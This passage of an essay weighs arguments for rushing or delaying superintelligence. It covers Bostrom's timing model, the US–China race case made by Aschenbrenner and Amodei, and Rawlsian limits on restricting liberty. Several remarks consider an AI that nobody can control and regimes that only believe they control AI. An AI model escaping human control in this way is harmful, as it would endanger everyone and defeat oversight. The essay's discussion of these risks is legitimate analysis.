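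Safety tests can make the best launch date earlier or later. In Bostrom's version, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. These tests expose a very dangerous system fairly reliably but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. When AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results justify launching sooner. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

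### Who gains from hurrying

The best launch date differs from person to person. A 75-year-old with cancer is much less likely than a healthy 25-year-old to survive a twenty-year wait for a safer launch. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

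Someone could reply that about 70 years is a full life, and that dying at 30 is a tragedy in a way that dying at 80 is not. On that view, the young have the strongest claim to protection, and the launch should come much later. Bostrom thinks people hold this view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He adds that old people tend to value their remaining time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

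The case for helping the worst off assumes that they would receive the treatments. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit most, and his calculations give the same long life to everyone who survives the launch. If the rich got the cures decades before the poor, the poor would have much less reason to want a fast launch.

### Adding freedom to the formula

Bostrom's formula has no separate term for freedom, but *q* can include anything that makes a year of life better or worse. Suppose a government permanently takes away people's liberties to reach superintelligence, and people consider a year of that life half as good as a year of life now. Then *q*₁ is half of *q*₀, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/(0.5 × 1,400), or about 94%. This is only three percentage points lower than if the quality of life had stayed the same.

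If people can expect only 60 more years, those years at half quality are worth 30 years of life now, which is less than the 40 they would have had anyway. The break-even risk falls from 33% to below zero, so launching would leave people worse off even if it were perfectly safe. The first three rows of this table give Bostrom's own thresholds, and the last adds the loss of freedom.

| Quality of life after launch | Break-even risk, 1,400 years expected | Break-even risk, 60 years expected |
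|---|---|---|
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Half as good | 94.3% | Below zero |

If the launch were safe, 1,400 more years of life would be worth choosing even if they were only one-thirtieth as good as life today, because they would equal about 47 years at today's quality (1,400/30).

Liberties lost before the launch matter even less in this calculation. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in ten years, with a 20% risk that doesn't depend on the date, and that a government could speed this up with measures that halve everyone's quality of life until it arrives. On Bostrom's figures, the measures would be worthwhile if they brought the launch forward by about two and a half months. With the real death rate, they would have to bring it forward by about seven months. This result depends on the risk staying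 fixed. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, then with the real death rate, launching in year nine instead of year ten gains nothing, and the measures would do harm without any benefit.

In this model, a long enough unfree life outweighs a shorter free one, however low its quality score, as long as it is worth living at all. People who put liberty first therefore have to reject the form of the model, rather than just give unfree lives a lower score. They could give liberty lexical priority over length of life, or treat it as a limit on what anyone may do to make other people's lives longer.

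Bostrom's quality weights are always positive, so they exclude lives that are not worth living. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that this leaves out one of the worst possibilities, in which an AI that obeys a few powerful people lets them hold everyone else in servitude with no escape. A long lifespan would then make things worse. If a year of such servitude is as bad as a year of ordinary life is good, and the launch carries no risk of extinction, launching would break even at a 49% chance of servitude, about half the break-even chance of death. People who fear permanent tyranny therefore have a stronger argument within the model than people who expect to be somewhat less free.

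### What people actually want

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out most of what people want. It counts how long and how well they live but gives no weight to their hopes for future generations. He suggests asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He expects that they would not say 95%, or 20%, or even 1%, and would more likely ask what the questioner had been smoking. Someone could answer that people are confused about their own interests and that the calculation reveals what they would want if they thought clearly. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he doesn't favour a kind that gives people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everybody. (He also thinks that most of the world's population should have to consent first.)

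Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help her make it. He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but studies it separately because it may be part of a more plausible view. People care about their children, which favours waiting, but also about their parents, which favours hurrying.

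This reply shows that Bostrom doesn't want to impose the operation on anyone. But a heart patient chooses only for herself, whereas everyone on Earth would have to undergo this operation together, including people who would have refused it. Anyone who used the calculation to justify overriding them would need a further argument, which Bostrom doesn't supply.

Häggström may also overestimate how much people care about future generations. Another commenter cited a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way, but that many more do when asked to think about the long-term consequences. These preferences seem to be real but easily changed by the wording of the question, so neither side can safely claim to know what the public wants.

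### Killing 97% of humanity

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his formula could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A commenter concluded that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is worth accepting for the sake of a 1,400-year life, then so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% long lives. The two are identical in the formula. The second plan is arguably better, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous.

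Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that launching would raise life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out much else that matters, including how the gains and losses are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if both have the same expected results. The lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had faced the same odds.

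These are good replies, but the second makes the calculation less useful to anyone who wants to restrict freedom. It implies that how a result comes about can matter, as well as how many years people live. If that is true of killing, it seems true of jailing critics or overriding elections too. A government that did those things to reach superintelligence sooner would be doing much more than allowing technology to progress.

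### Postponing for ever

The same commenter worried that the launch might never happen. Suppose the calculated best delay is three years. A year later, the people then alive would again have 40 years left on average, so the calculated delay might again be three years, and so on.

This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the right moment to launch depends on how far the risk has fallen. After a year of safety work the risk would be lower, and someone who repeated the calculation would find two years left to wait. If safety work stopped completely, it would be best to launch immediately, unless the risk was still above 97%.

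Real people may behave differently. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. Delay could also continue without anyone being irrational. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, by which time other healthy people will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

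Bostrom does not conclude from this that governments should speed AI up. Nobody fully controls the timing, attempts to change it have other effects, and a badly designed pause could itself do harm. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", so anyone who cites it in favour of restricting freedom is going further than he does.

### Counting future people

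Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. Humanity could eventually settle a vast region of space, so by his most conservative estimate, every second of delay loses at least a hundred trillion possible lives. He still argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of that time, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

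The two papers count different people, so they don't contradict each other. In 2003 Bostrom had already noted that someone with a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of his conclusion. Because of this difference, the case for hurrying depends largely on how much weight future generations get.

Giving even modest weight to humanity's survival makes the optimal wait much longer. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model, assuming people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk of universal death at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. An immediate launch was no longer optimal in any case the commenter tested.

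This calculation omits the dangers that come with a long wait. In the same discussion, Bostrom pointed out that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could devastate civilisation before superintelligence arrived. If humanity were safe from such disasters and people no longer aged, he wrote, even the person-affecting view would probably favour a much slower and more cautious pace. Medical research that doesn't need superintelligence could therefore extend lives first, and each advance would reduce the harm done by waiting.

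## The argument from rival autocracies

Another argument for "AI first" values freedom above everything else and treats AI as its defence against autocracies. It runs as follows:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that may soon follow it, gives whoever has it decisive power over everyone else.
2. If free societies don't build it first, an autocracy will.
3. An autocracy with that power would end freedom, perhaps for good.
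4. So free societies must get there first and accept whatever that takes.

Since the race is meant to protect freedom, supporters of this argument cannot consistently ask a government to destroy its own people's freedom in order to win.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States should tighten security at its AI laboratories, build its computing clusters at home and keep a healthy lead over China, perhaps two years. Once China saw that it had lost, the United States would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of weapons. Lawfare noted at the time that he was also raising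 millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would gain a clear lead by securing its own chip supply and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the possible result as long-term hegemony for Western democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warns of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" but also of democracies using AI against their own people. He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese companies.

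Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been more accurate about technology than about politics. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review from March, found that investment in infrastructure had exceeded his predictions and benchmark scores had roughly matched them, while governments had done less than he expected. The AI model Claude did most of the grading. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Dubach (2026) counted eight forecasts about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May, and eight about political economy that had failed. AGI by 2027 is still an open question, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts make it look more plausible than it did in the spring.

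Aschenbrenner was right that competition with China would intensify. But he expected China to rely on stealing American algorithms, and he didn't expect open-weight models to stay near the frontier. Chinese companies have since innovated on their own and released open models that are only months behind. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard that reuses his title, treats the success of open models as his clearest miss. Their success matters for the argument because a lead is worth less when anyone can download a model nearly as good.

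### Decisive power

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that superintelligence would be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the coalition's lead in technology.

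Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and China has hundreds. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, and that swarms of tiny drones could disable them. Amodei raises similar possibilities but accepts that the nuclear deterrent might still work. An attacker would have to find almost every weapon on the first attempt, because one surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. It is harder to dismiss Amodei's other suggestion, that one country might take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever giving its target a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

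A lead also might not last. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI helps to build the next, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a leader could put up barriers that make catching up practically impossible. But a rival six months behind could reach the same feedback loop six months later, so the loop makes each month of lead a bigger advantage without by itself lengthening the lead. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to stop the rival, perhaps by sabotage or by cutting off its chips.

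Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, makes a more modest claim than Aschenbrenner does. It says "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, when the contest will be continuous. If that is right, a free society that fell behind for a year would be in danger but might recover. Emergency powers would also be harder to justify, because nobody could say when the emergency would end.

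### Whether China would build it anyway

China has skilled researchers and plenty of cheap electricity. Aschenbrenner says it added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. But it lacks chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by smuggling in American chips, renting them in other countries and using *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

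This is a problem for the second premise. If Chinese laboratories depend on American chips and copy American models, they would probably go more slowly if American companies did. China could probably still build AGI on its own eventually, so the premise may well hold in the long run. But if American companies delayed by a month, China would probably gain less than a month on them.

It is also unclear whether the Chinese government is racing towards AGI. A commenter under *How did Leopold do?* argued that Chinese spending on AI is tiny compared with American spending, and that Beijing has discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei. A government that expected the next two years to be decisive would hardly do that. Anthropic, however, points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Both accounts can be true if Beijing wants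 a strong AI industry but doesn't think AGI is close. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to change its mind as AI improves, and American talk of a race, like that in Trump's 2025 order, could contribute to that change.

### Whether its rule would last

Past dictators needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refused. Amodei thinks AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines perfectly obedient robot police, and lie detectors that find disloyal citizens before they act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds a slower danger, that states will have less reason to respond to their citizens once AI replaces the labour, taxes and military service that citizens provide.

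*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Hackers and AI agents can attack them from a distance, and the state can't punish an AI agent or appeal to its sense of loyalty and sacrifice. This is a good objection as long as AI is hard to control, but a dictator whose AI reliably obeyed him wouldn't need its loyalty. Permanent tyranny therefore depends on a regime learning to control AI, which nobody has fully done, and a regime that wrongly believed it had succeeded could endanger everyone.

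Even if the third premise is true, winning the race would not save everybody. Amodei warns that several powers with equally strong AI could each repress their own people, and that this may be the default outcome inside China. In that case, the Chinese would be the first to lose any hope of freedom. Aschenbrenner's deal includes a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, so its people could remain under the same government, which would now have some of the benefits of superintelligence. Amodei hopes a dominant coalition of democracies could limit such abuses, but doing so would require the interference Aschenbrenner wants to rule out.

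### When racing is the best choice

Suppose a free society and its rival must each decide whether to race or hold back. Each cell in the table shows the free society's result first and the rival's second, out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| No agreement | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Free society holds back | 80, 80 | 10, 90 |
| Free society races | 90, 10 | 40, 40 |

If the rival holds back, the free society gets 90 by racing and 80 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 40 by racing and 10 by holding back. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both race and get 40, although both would get 80 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

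An agreement to hold back can change the result if inspectors are likely to catch a cheat in time. Let *p* be the chance that they do, and suppose the honest side then starts racing too, so that both get 40. A side that cheats while the other keeps its word can expect

40*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 50*p*

Keeping the agreement is worth 80, so cheating pays only if *p* is below 20%. If *p* is 50%, the table becomes:

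| Enforceable agreement | Rival keeps it | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Free society keeps it | 80, 80 | 25, 65 |
| Free society cheats | 65, 25 | 40, 40 |

Racing is no longer best in every case. The free society should keep the agreement if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to keep it too.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", in effect because he thinks *p* would be too low. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheat could win before anyone reacted. He may be right about a period of very fast progress. But he also expects the largest computing clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, and a government would struggle to hide anything that big. Inspectors would have a better chance of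 detecting cheating while AGI still needs enormous data centres than after researchers learn to build it with less.

Racing can be a mistake even without an agreement. In the first table, racing is the right reply to a racing rival only because 40 is more than 10. If a close race would probably end in war, or in an AI that nobody could control, the 40 might really be a 5, and the free society would do better to hold back. The physicist Max Tegmark takes roughly this view in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that Amodei's strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China, mainly because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the 90 is wrong as well, because a country that builds an AI it can't control hasn't won.

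Aschenbrenner and Anthropic don't recommend going as fast as possible either. They want a long lead partly because it would give the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might need to pause for six months during the fastest progress, which it could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from the "several months" it estimated in May. A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, and slowing the rival leaves more time for safety work.

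### Challenging autocracies first

In *Live Free or AGI*, Yunits replies that free societies could liberate autocracies first, but he doesn't explain how. He could mean economic pressure and help for dissidents, which would be similar to Amodei's proposal that democracies should use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. Yunits could also mean removing governments by force. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) that countries rarely became democratic after foreigners overthrew their governments. Invading China would also mean attacking a nuclear power.

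Threatening to liberate a rival also gives it a stronger reason to race. In the first table, the rival gets 80 if both sides hold back. If it expects the free society to overthrow it even then, it may get only 10 by holding back, and building AGI becomes its best hope of survival. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference is meant to prevent this, although a rival might not believe it.

The race itself could also cause a war. Aschenbrenner expects a "tremendous" temptation to strike first, because a country about to fall permanently behind has little time to destroy its rival's data centres. He adds that about 2027, when he expects AGI, is also when some observers expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

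### The power that racing builds

A government that wanted to win quickly might put the best AI in a few hands, keep it secret and tie it closely to the armed forces. All of this would also help someone who wanted to become a dictator.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier explain the danger with an idea from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). Liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to restrain it. The book calls a state that is too weak to protect people's rights an "absent Leviathan" and one that is too strong a "despotic Leviathan". Free countries occupy the narrow corridor between the two, and stay there only while state and society keep each other in check. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives some of the book's examples: the Democratic Republic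 of the Congo has an absent Leviathan, China has a despotic one, and Britain and the United States are in the corridor.

AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. If it spreads to private groups faster than governments can adapt, criminals or insurgents could overwhelm the state. If the state controls it, officials could watch everyone and enforce every rule. Bullock and colleagues mention Tesla's 2022 recall of driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and the police mostly let them. A government that could enforce every law this strictly against people would be oppressive even if each law were reasonable. AI could also replace the officials who carry out orders, which would leave very few people making decisions unless someone built in outside control.

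Restricting AGI to a few guarded laboratories makes it harder for criminals to get, which reduces the risk of an absent Leviathan. It also increases the risk of a despotic one, because whoever controls those laboratories gains power over everyone else in the country. Bullock and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, but they don't think a lead alone would keep a country free.

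In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell imagined a world so threatening that "specialists on violence", such as soldiers and police, became the most powerful group even in democracies. They would keep democratic language but get rid of real elections, and they would use the fear of attack to keep people obedient. Lasswell meant this as a possibility to guard against. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University, describes a modern scenario close to Lasswell's, in which the US government uses emergency powers to seize control of OpenAI and similar AGI systems, and the world enters an "AI Cold War" of great prosperity and constant preparation for war.

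The Cold War only partly supports Lasswell's fear. The FBI spied on civil rights leaders, and thousands of Americans lost their jobs because of loyalty investigations. But the United States kept its elections, its courts and most of its private economy through forty years of rivalry. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), attributes this to Americans' distrust of central government, which limited taxes, conscription and economic planning. Those limits mattered because the government needed taxpayers, soldiers and private companies to cooperate. A government with AGI might need their cooperation much less.

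Amodei accepts much of this objection. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party, and worries about too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He wants an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance or domestic mass propaganda. For other uses, his rule is that democracies should not become more like their adversaries. That rule is sensible, but somebody has to enforce it against a government that believes it is losing. Democracies don't always restrain themselves in peacetime, either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites the international market in surveillance technology as evidence that authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian countries.

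### Companies that appeal to democracy

Some critics object to who is deciding to race. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both praise democracy but have never asked the public whether it wants what they are building. In 2016 Altman said OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but the company never created one. The article also cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The article concludes that voters would probably end the project.

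The survey doesn't show that, because people can worry about AI and still not want China to have the best models. Companies in free countries also don't normally hold a vote before launching a product. But anyone who says the race is for democracy should at least accept the decisions of elected governments. Anthropic writes that responsibility for shaping AI should rest with elected governments. If so, legislatures must be able to regulate or stop AI companies, even when this reduces the lead. Trump has instead cited the race as a reason to attack laws that elected state legislators passed.

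### What the argument could justify

Export controls are the easiest restriction to defend on these grounds. They limit a few companies' freedom to sell chips and chip-making equipment, but they don't restrict anyone's speech or vote. They lengthen the lead by slowing the rival. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The controls could encourage China to develop its own chips, although Anthropic sees little evidence that it is catching up. They could also increase the danger of war if Beijing believed it was about to fall behind permanently.

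The argument also supports better security at laboratories. A long lead is useless if a spy can copy the finished model, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories. Companies can check their staff's backgrounds and limit who has access to a model without restricting anybody outside the company. But preventing theft doesn't require hiding safety problems from auditors or legislators. Nor does it justify excluding researchers because they are Chinese, which would drive away many of the people who created the lead.

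Overriding local votes against data centres is harder to justify. Aschenbrenner thinks China's best chance is to build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, so enough local refusals could matter. But the United States already has far more computing power, and one township's refusal would barely change that. A government would have to show that the refusals together threatened the lead, and that it couldn't win residents over by paying them more. It would need similar evidence to strike down state safety laws, particularly since supporters of a long lead want it partly for the sake of safety.

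The argument doesn't support jailing critics, monitoring the whole population or postponing elections. These measures would do little to keep chips or algorithms away from China, and they would take away the freedoms the race is supposed to protect. A government could call them temporary and promise that people would get back more freedom than they gave up, but the threat from China doesn't show that this would be a fair exchange or that the government would keep its promise.

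## May liberty be restricted now for the sake of later liberty?

Suppose the government were certain to keep that promise. It restricts people's freedom for some years, AGI arrives, and everyone then gets back more freedom than they gave up. The exchange might still be wrong, which is a separate question from whether anyone should trust a government to carry it out.

### Freedom through abundance

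The exchange makes sense only if AGI would make people freer, which people usually expect because they think AGI would make them rich. In *Capital*, Marx wrote that the "realm of freedom" begins only where people no longer have to work to meet their needs. He gave an example in which people work three hours a day to produce a surplus, on top of the hours they need to support themselves. If supporting themselves takes nine hours, they work twelve in total, but if higher productivity cuts the nine hours to three, they can produce the surplus in a six-hour day. Marx called a shorter working day the "basic prerequisite" of freedom.

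Free time was only part of what he wanted. In the same passage he wrote that people can also be free while they work, if they control production together instead of being ruled by it. AGI alone could bring free time, but if a few companies owned it, nobody else would gain any control over production.

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that technology and investment would end scarcity within a century. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold and thought people might work 15 hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown by about as much as he predicted, but full-time workers there still work 35 to 40 hours a week or more. One likely reason, which Marx had noticed, is that people's wants grow along with their ability to satisfy them. If so, a promise to restore freedom "once there is enough"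 sets no clear date for restoring it. Keynes also asked people to wait, since he thought they would have to go on treating avarice as a virtue for another hundred years because it was useful. But he did not ask anyone to give up the vote in the meantime.

In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues that a person is really free to do something only if she has the means to do it as well as the right. He would therefore pay everyone the highest unconditional income the economy could sustain, and AGI might raise that income enormously. But his free society also has secure rights and lets each person own herself, and he ranks both above opportunity. The ranking is soft, so he would accept a small loss of security, but not a large one, for a large gain in opportunity.

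Leaders of AI companies mostly talk about the means to use liberty, such as money and free time. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, which he thought could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. Elon Musk predicted in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. Someone living on a payment like Altman's could do much more with her time, but she would depend on whoever could stop it.

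More technology doesn't always feel like more freedom. Yunits mentions in *Live Free or AGI* that he never replaced his phone after it died, and that he feels he lives more freely without it. Still, most poor people would be freer in an important way if they were rich, and AGI might make them rich. It is harder to decide whether a society may take away other freedoms to achieve this.

### Rawls's priority of liberty

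In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) gives the best-known argument against restricting liberty now for the sake of later liberty. He imagines people choosing their society's rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, religion, talents or generation, so they can't favour themselves. Rawls argues that they would guarantee everyone the same basic liberties, and would allow inequalities of wealth and power only if these benefited everybody, including the worst off. They would also agree that no economic gain could justify giving up any of these liberties. Rawls concludes that "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". A society may narrow everyone's liberties if this strengthens the whole system of liberties, and may give some people less liberty than others only if those people could accept the arrangement.

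The fairly short list of basic liberties includes voting and holding office, free speech and assembly, freedom of conscience, freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property. Rawls leaves out freedom of contract and the right to own factories or natural resources. Much of what governments and companies already do for AI therefore falls outside the rule, including export controls on chips and probably training on copyrighted books. Overriding a town's vote on a data centre is less clear, because the residents lose their say over the site but keep an equal vote in the state that overruled them. Jailing critics or postponing elections would break the rule directly.

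In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture revising his theory, Rawls (1981) argues that a government may not deny some groups equal political liberties because they might use them to block policies needed for economic growth, a case very like this one. Nor may it draft people unequally in wartime because that would disrupt society least. It may *regulate* a liberty, though, as a chairman does when he has people speak one at a time. A noise limit on protests outside a data centre would regulate speech, while a ban on arguing against data centres would restrict it.

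Rawls also has an answer for people who think abundance is freedom. On his account, poverty reduces the *worth* of a person's liberty, meaning how much use she can make of it, but not the liberty itself. Most of what AGI might offer would increase the worth of liberty, and Rawls doesn't let a society restrict the liberties themselves to achieve that. He admits that this distinction is only a definition and settles nothing of substance. Someone who thinks that a freedom you can't use is hardly a freedom can reject it, so Rawls needs some other reason for putting the liberties first.

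### The exception for poor societies

Rawls allows an exception to this ranking. Where conditions don't yet let people exercise the basic liberties, a society may limit those liberties in order to create the conditions. The version of "AI first" that treats freedom as the goal has the same structure, since people accept less liberty now so that AGI can change the conditions and everyone can then be free. If the exception covers AGI, Rawls's theory permits this exchange.

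He allows such a restriction only if it is essential to the change, goes no further than necessary, and is part of a course that will actually lead to equal liberty. Meeting these conditions can justify limiting some political liberties, but not slavery, serfdom or religious persecution.

The United States fails this test. In 1981, Rawls thought it obvious that the country could already establish the basic liberties, and he added that the wealth required "need not be especially high". American income per head has roughly doubled since then, so no American government could plausibly claim that the country is too poor to guarantee free speech.

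China fails Rawls's test too, although it has much less liberty. It is richer than South Korea and Taiwan were when they became democracies in the late 1980s. The main obstacle to democracy there is that its rulers don't want free elections. Rawls doesn't count that as an unfavourable condition, because he asks whether a society could establish the liberties if the political will existed.

Poor countries have a better claim to restrict liberty now for the sake of later liberty. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and colleagues estimated that a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 would last about eight years on average, compared with about a hundred years at $4,000 to $6,000. Wealth does seem to help people keep their liberties, but poverty seldom makes political liberty impossible. India held its first national elections in 1951–52, when most of its adults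 couldn't read. Malawi is one of the poorest countries in the world, and in 2020 its judges annulled a flawed presidential election. Voters replaced the president in the rerun and replaced his successor in 2025.

Even if Malawi qualified, it couldn't use the exception for AGI. American and Chinese companies are doing most of the work, and jailing critics in Malawi wouldn't help them. The same is true of the other countries with the best claim to the exception. Countries that can bring AGI closer, such as the United States and China, have no claim to it.

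Rawls's theory doesn't justify combining the two by restricting Americans' liberty so that Malawians could be rich and secure in their own. Rawls insists on judging any unequal liberty from the position of the people who have less of it, and here those people would be Americans, who would be giving up liberties they could already exercise. A person who counts everyone's freedom equally, wherever they live, may still favor the plan.

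One of Rawls's own examples is harder for him. He imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree to enslave them instead. He thinks this could be an improvement because everyone risks capture and the alternative is death. A supporter of "AI first" could likewise say that a few years of restricted liberty are better than dying of old age. Rawls could correctly reply that the slavery in his example relieves a worse injustice, whereas ageing isn't something one person does to another, though this would be little comfort to somebody who was dying.

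Free societies do restrict basic liberties to save lives. During the Covid pandemic, many democracies banned gatherings, and New Zealand postponed its 2020 general election by four weeks. Most people seem to have found short restrictions acceptable when they applied to everybody, so a lexical ranking is probably too strict. But New Zealand's voters knew the new date, and the link between crowds and infection was direct. Postponing an election until AGI arrives would involve neither a known date nor such a direct link between the restriction and the lives saved.

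### Hart's criticism

In *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why self-interested people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would forbid themselves to trade liberty for wealth when they didn't yet know which they would prefer. Rawls expects them to judge each rule by its worst outcome. *Hart on Rawls on Liberty*, a teaching handout, sets out Hart's comparison of the two outcomes. If a society allows the trade, the worst-placed person is someone who wants to use the political liberties she has lost and doesn't care about the money. If it forbids the trade, the worst-placed person is someone poor who would gladly have given up her vote for a higher income. Nobody behind the veil can tell which of them is worse off.

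Hart suspected that Rawls was really relying on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who values political activity above comfort. It is a fine ideal, but a rational person might not share it.

AGI makes Hart's objection stronger. The poor woman in his comparison wanted a better standard of living, but a similar woman today might want a cure for a disease that will otherwise kill her. It would be much harder to tell her that her vote matters more.

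In 1971, Rawls argued for the priority of liberty partly on the grounds that as societies grow richer, further wealth matters less to people and liberty matters more. That is plausible if the further wealth means a second car, but much less so if it means several hundred more years of life. Rawls withdrew the argument in his 1981 lecture, for other reasons. His later defence doesn't depend on the benefits of growth being small, so large benefits from AGI wouldn't be enough to refute it.

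Rawls's later defence starts from two capacities he attributes to citizens, one for cooperating with others on fair terms and one for forming, revising and pursuing their own idea of a good life. People need the basic liberties to develop and use these capacities. Religious liberty is one example. A person behind the veil of ignorance doesn't know whether most of her neighbours will share her faith. If she accepted a rule that restricted minority faiths, hoping to be in the majority, Rawls says she would show that she did not know what a religious conviction was. He also argues that people's self-respect depends partly on their fellow citizens guaranteeing them the same liberties as everyone else.

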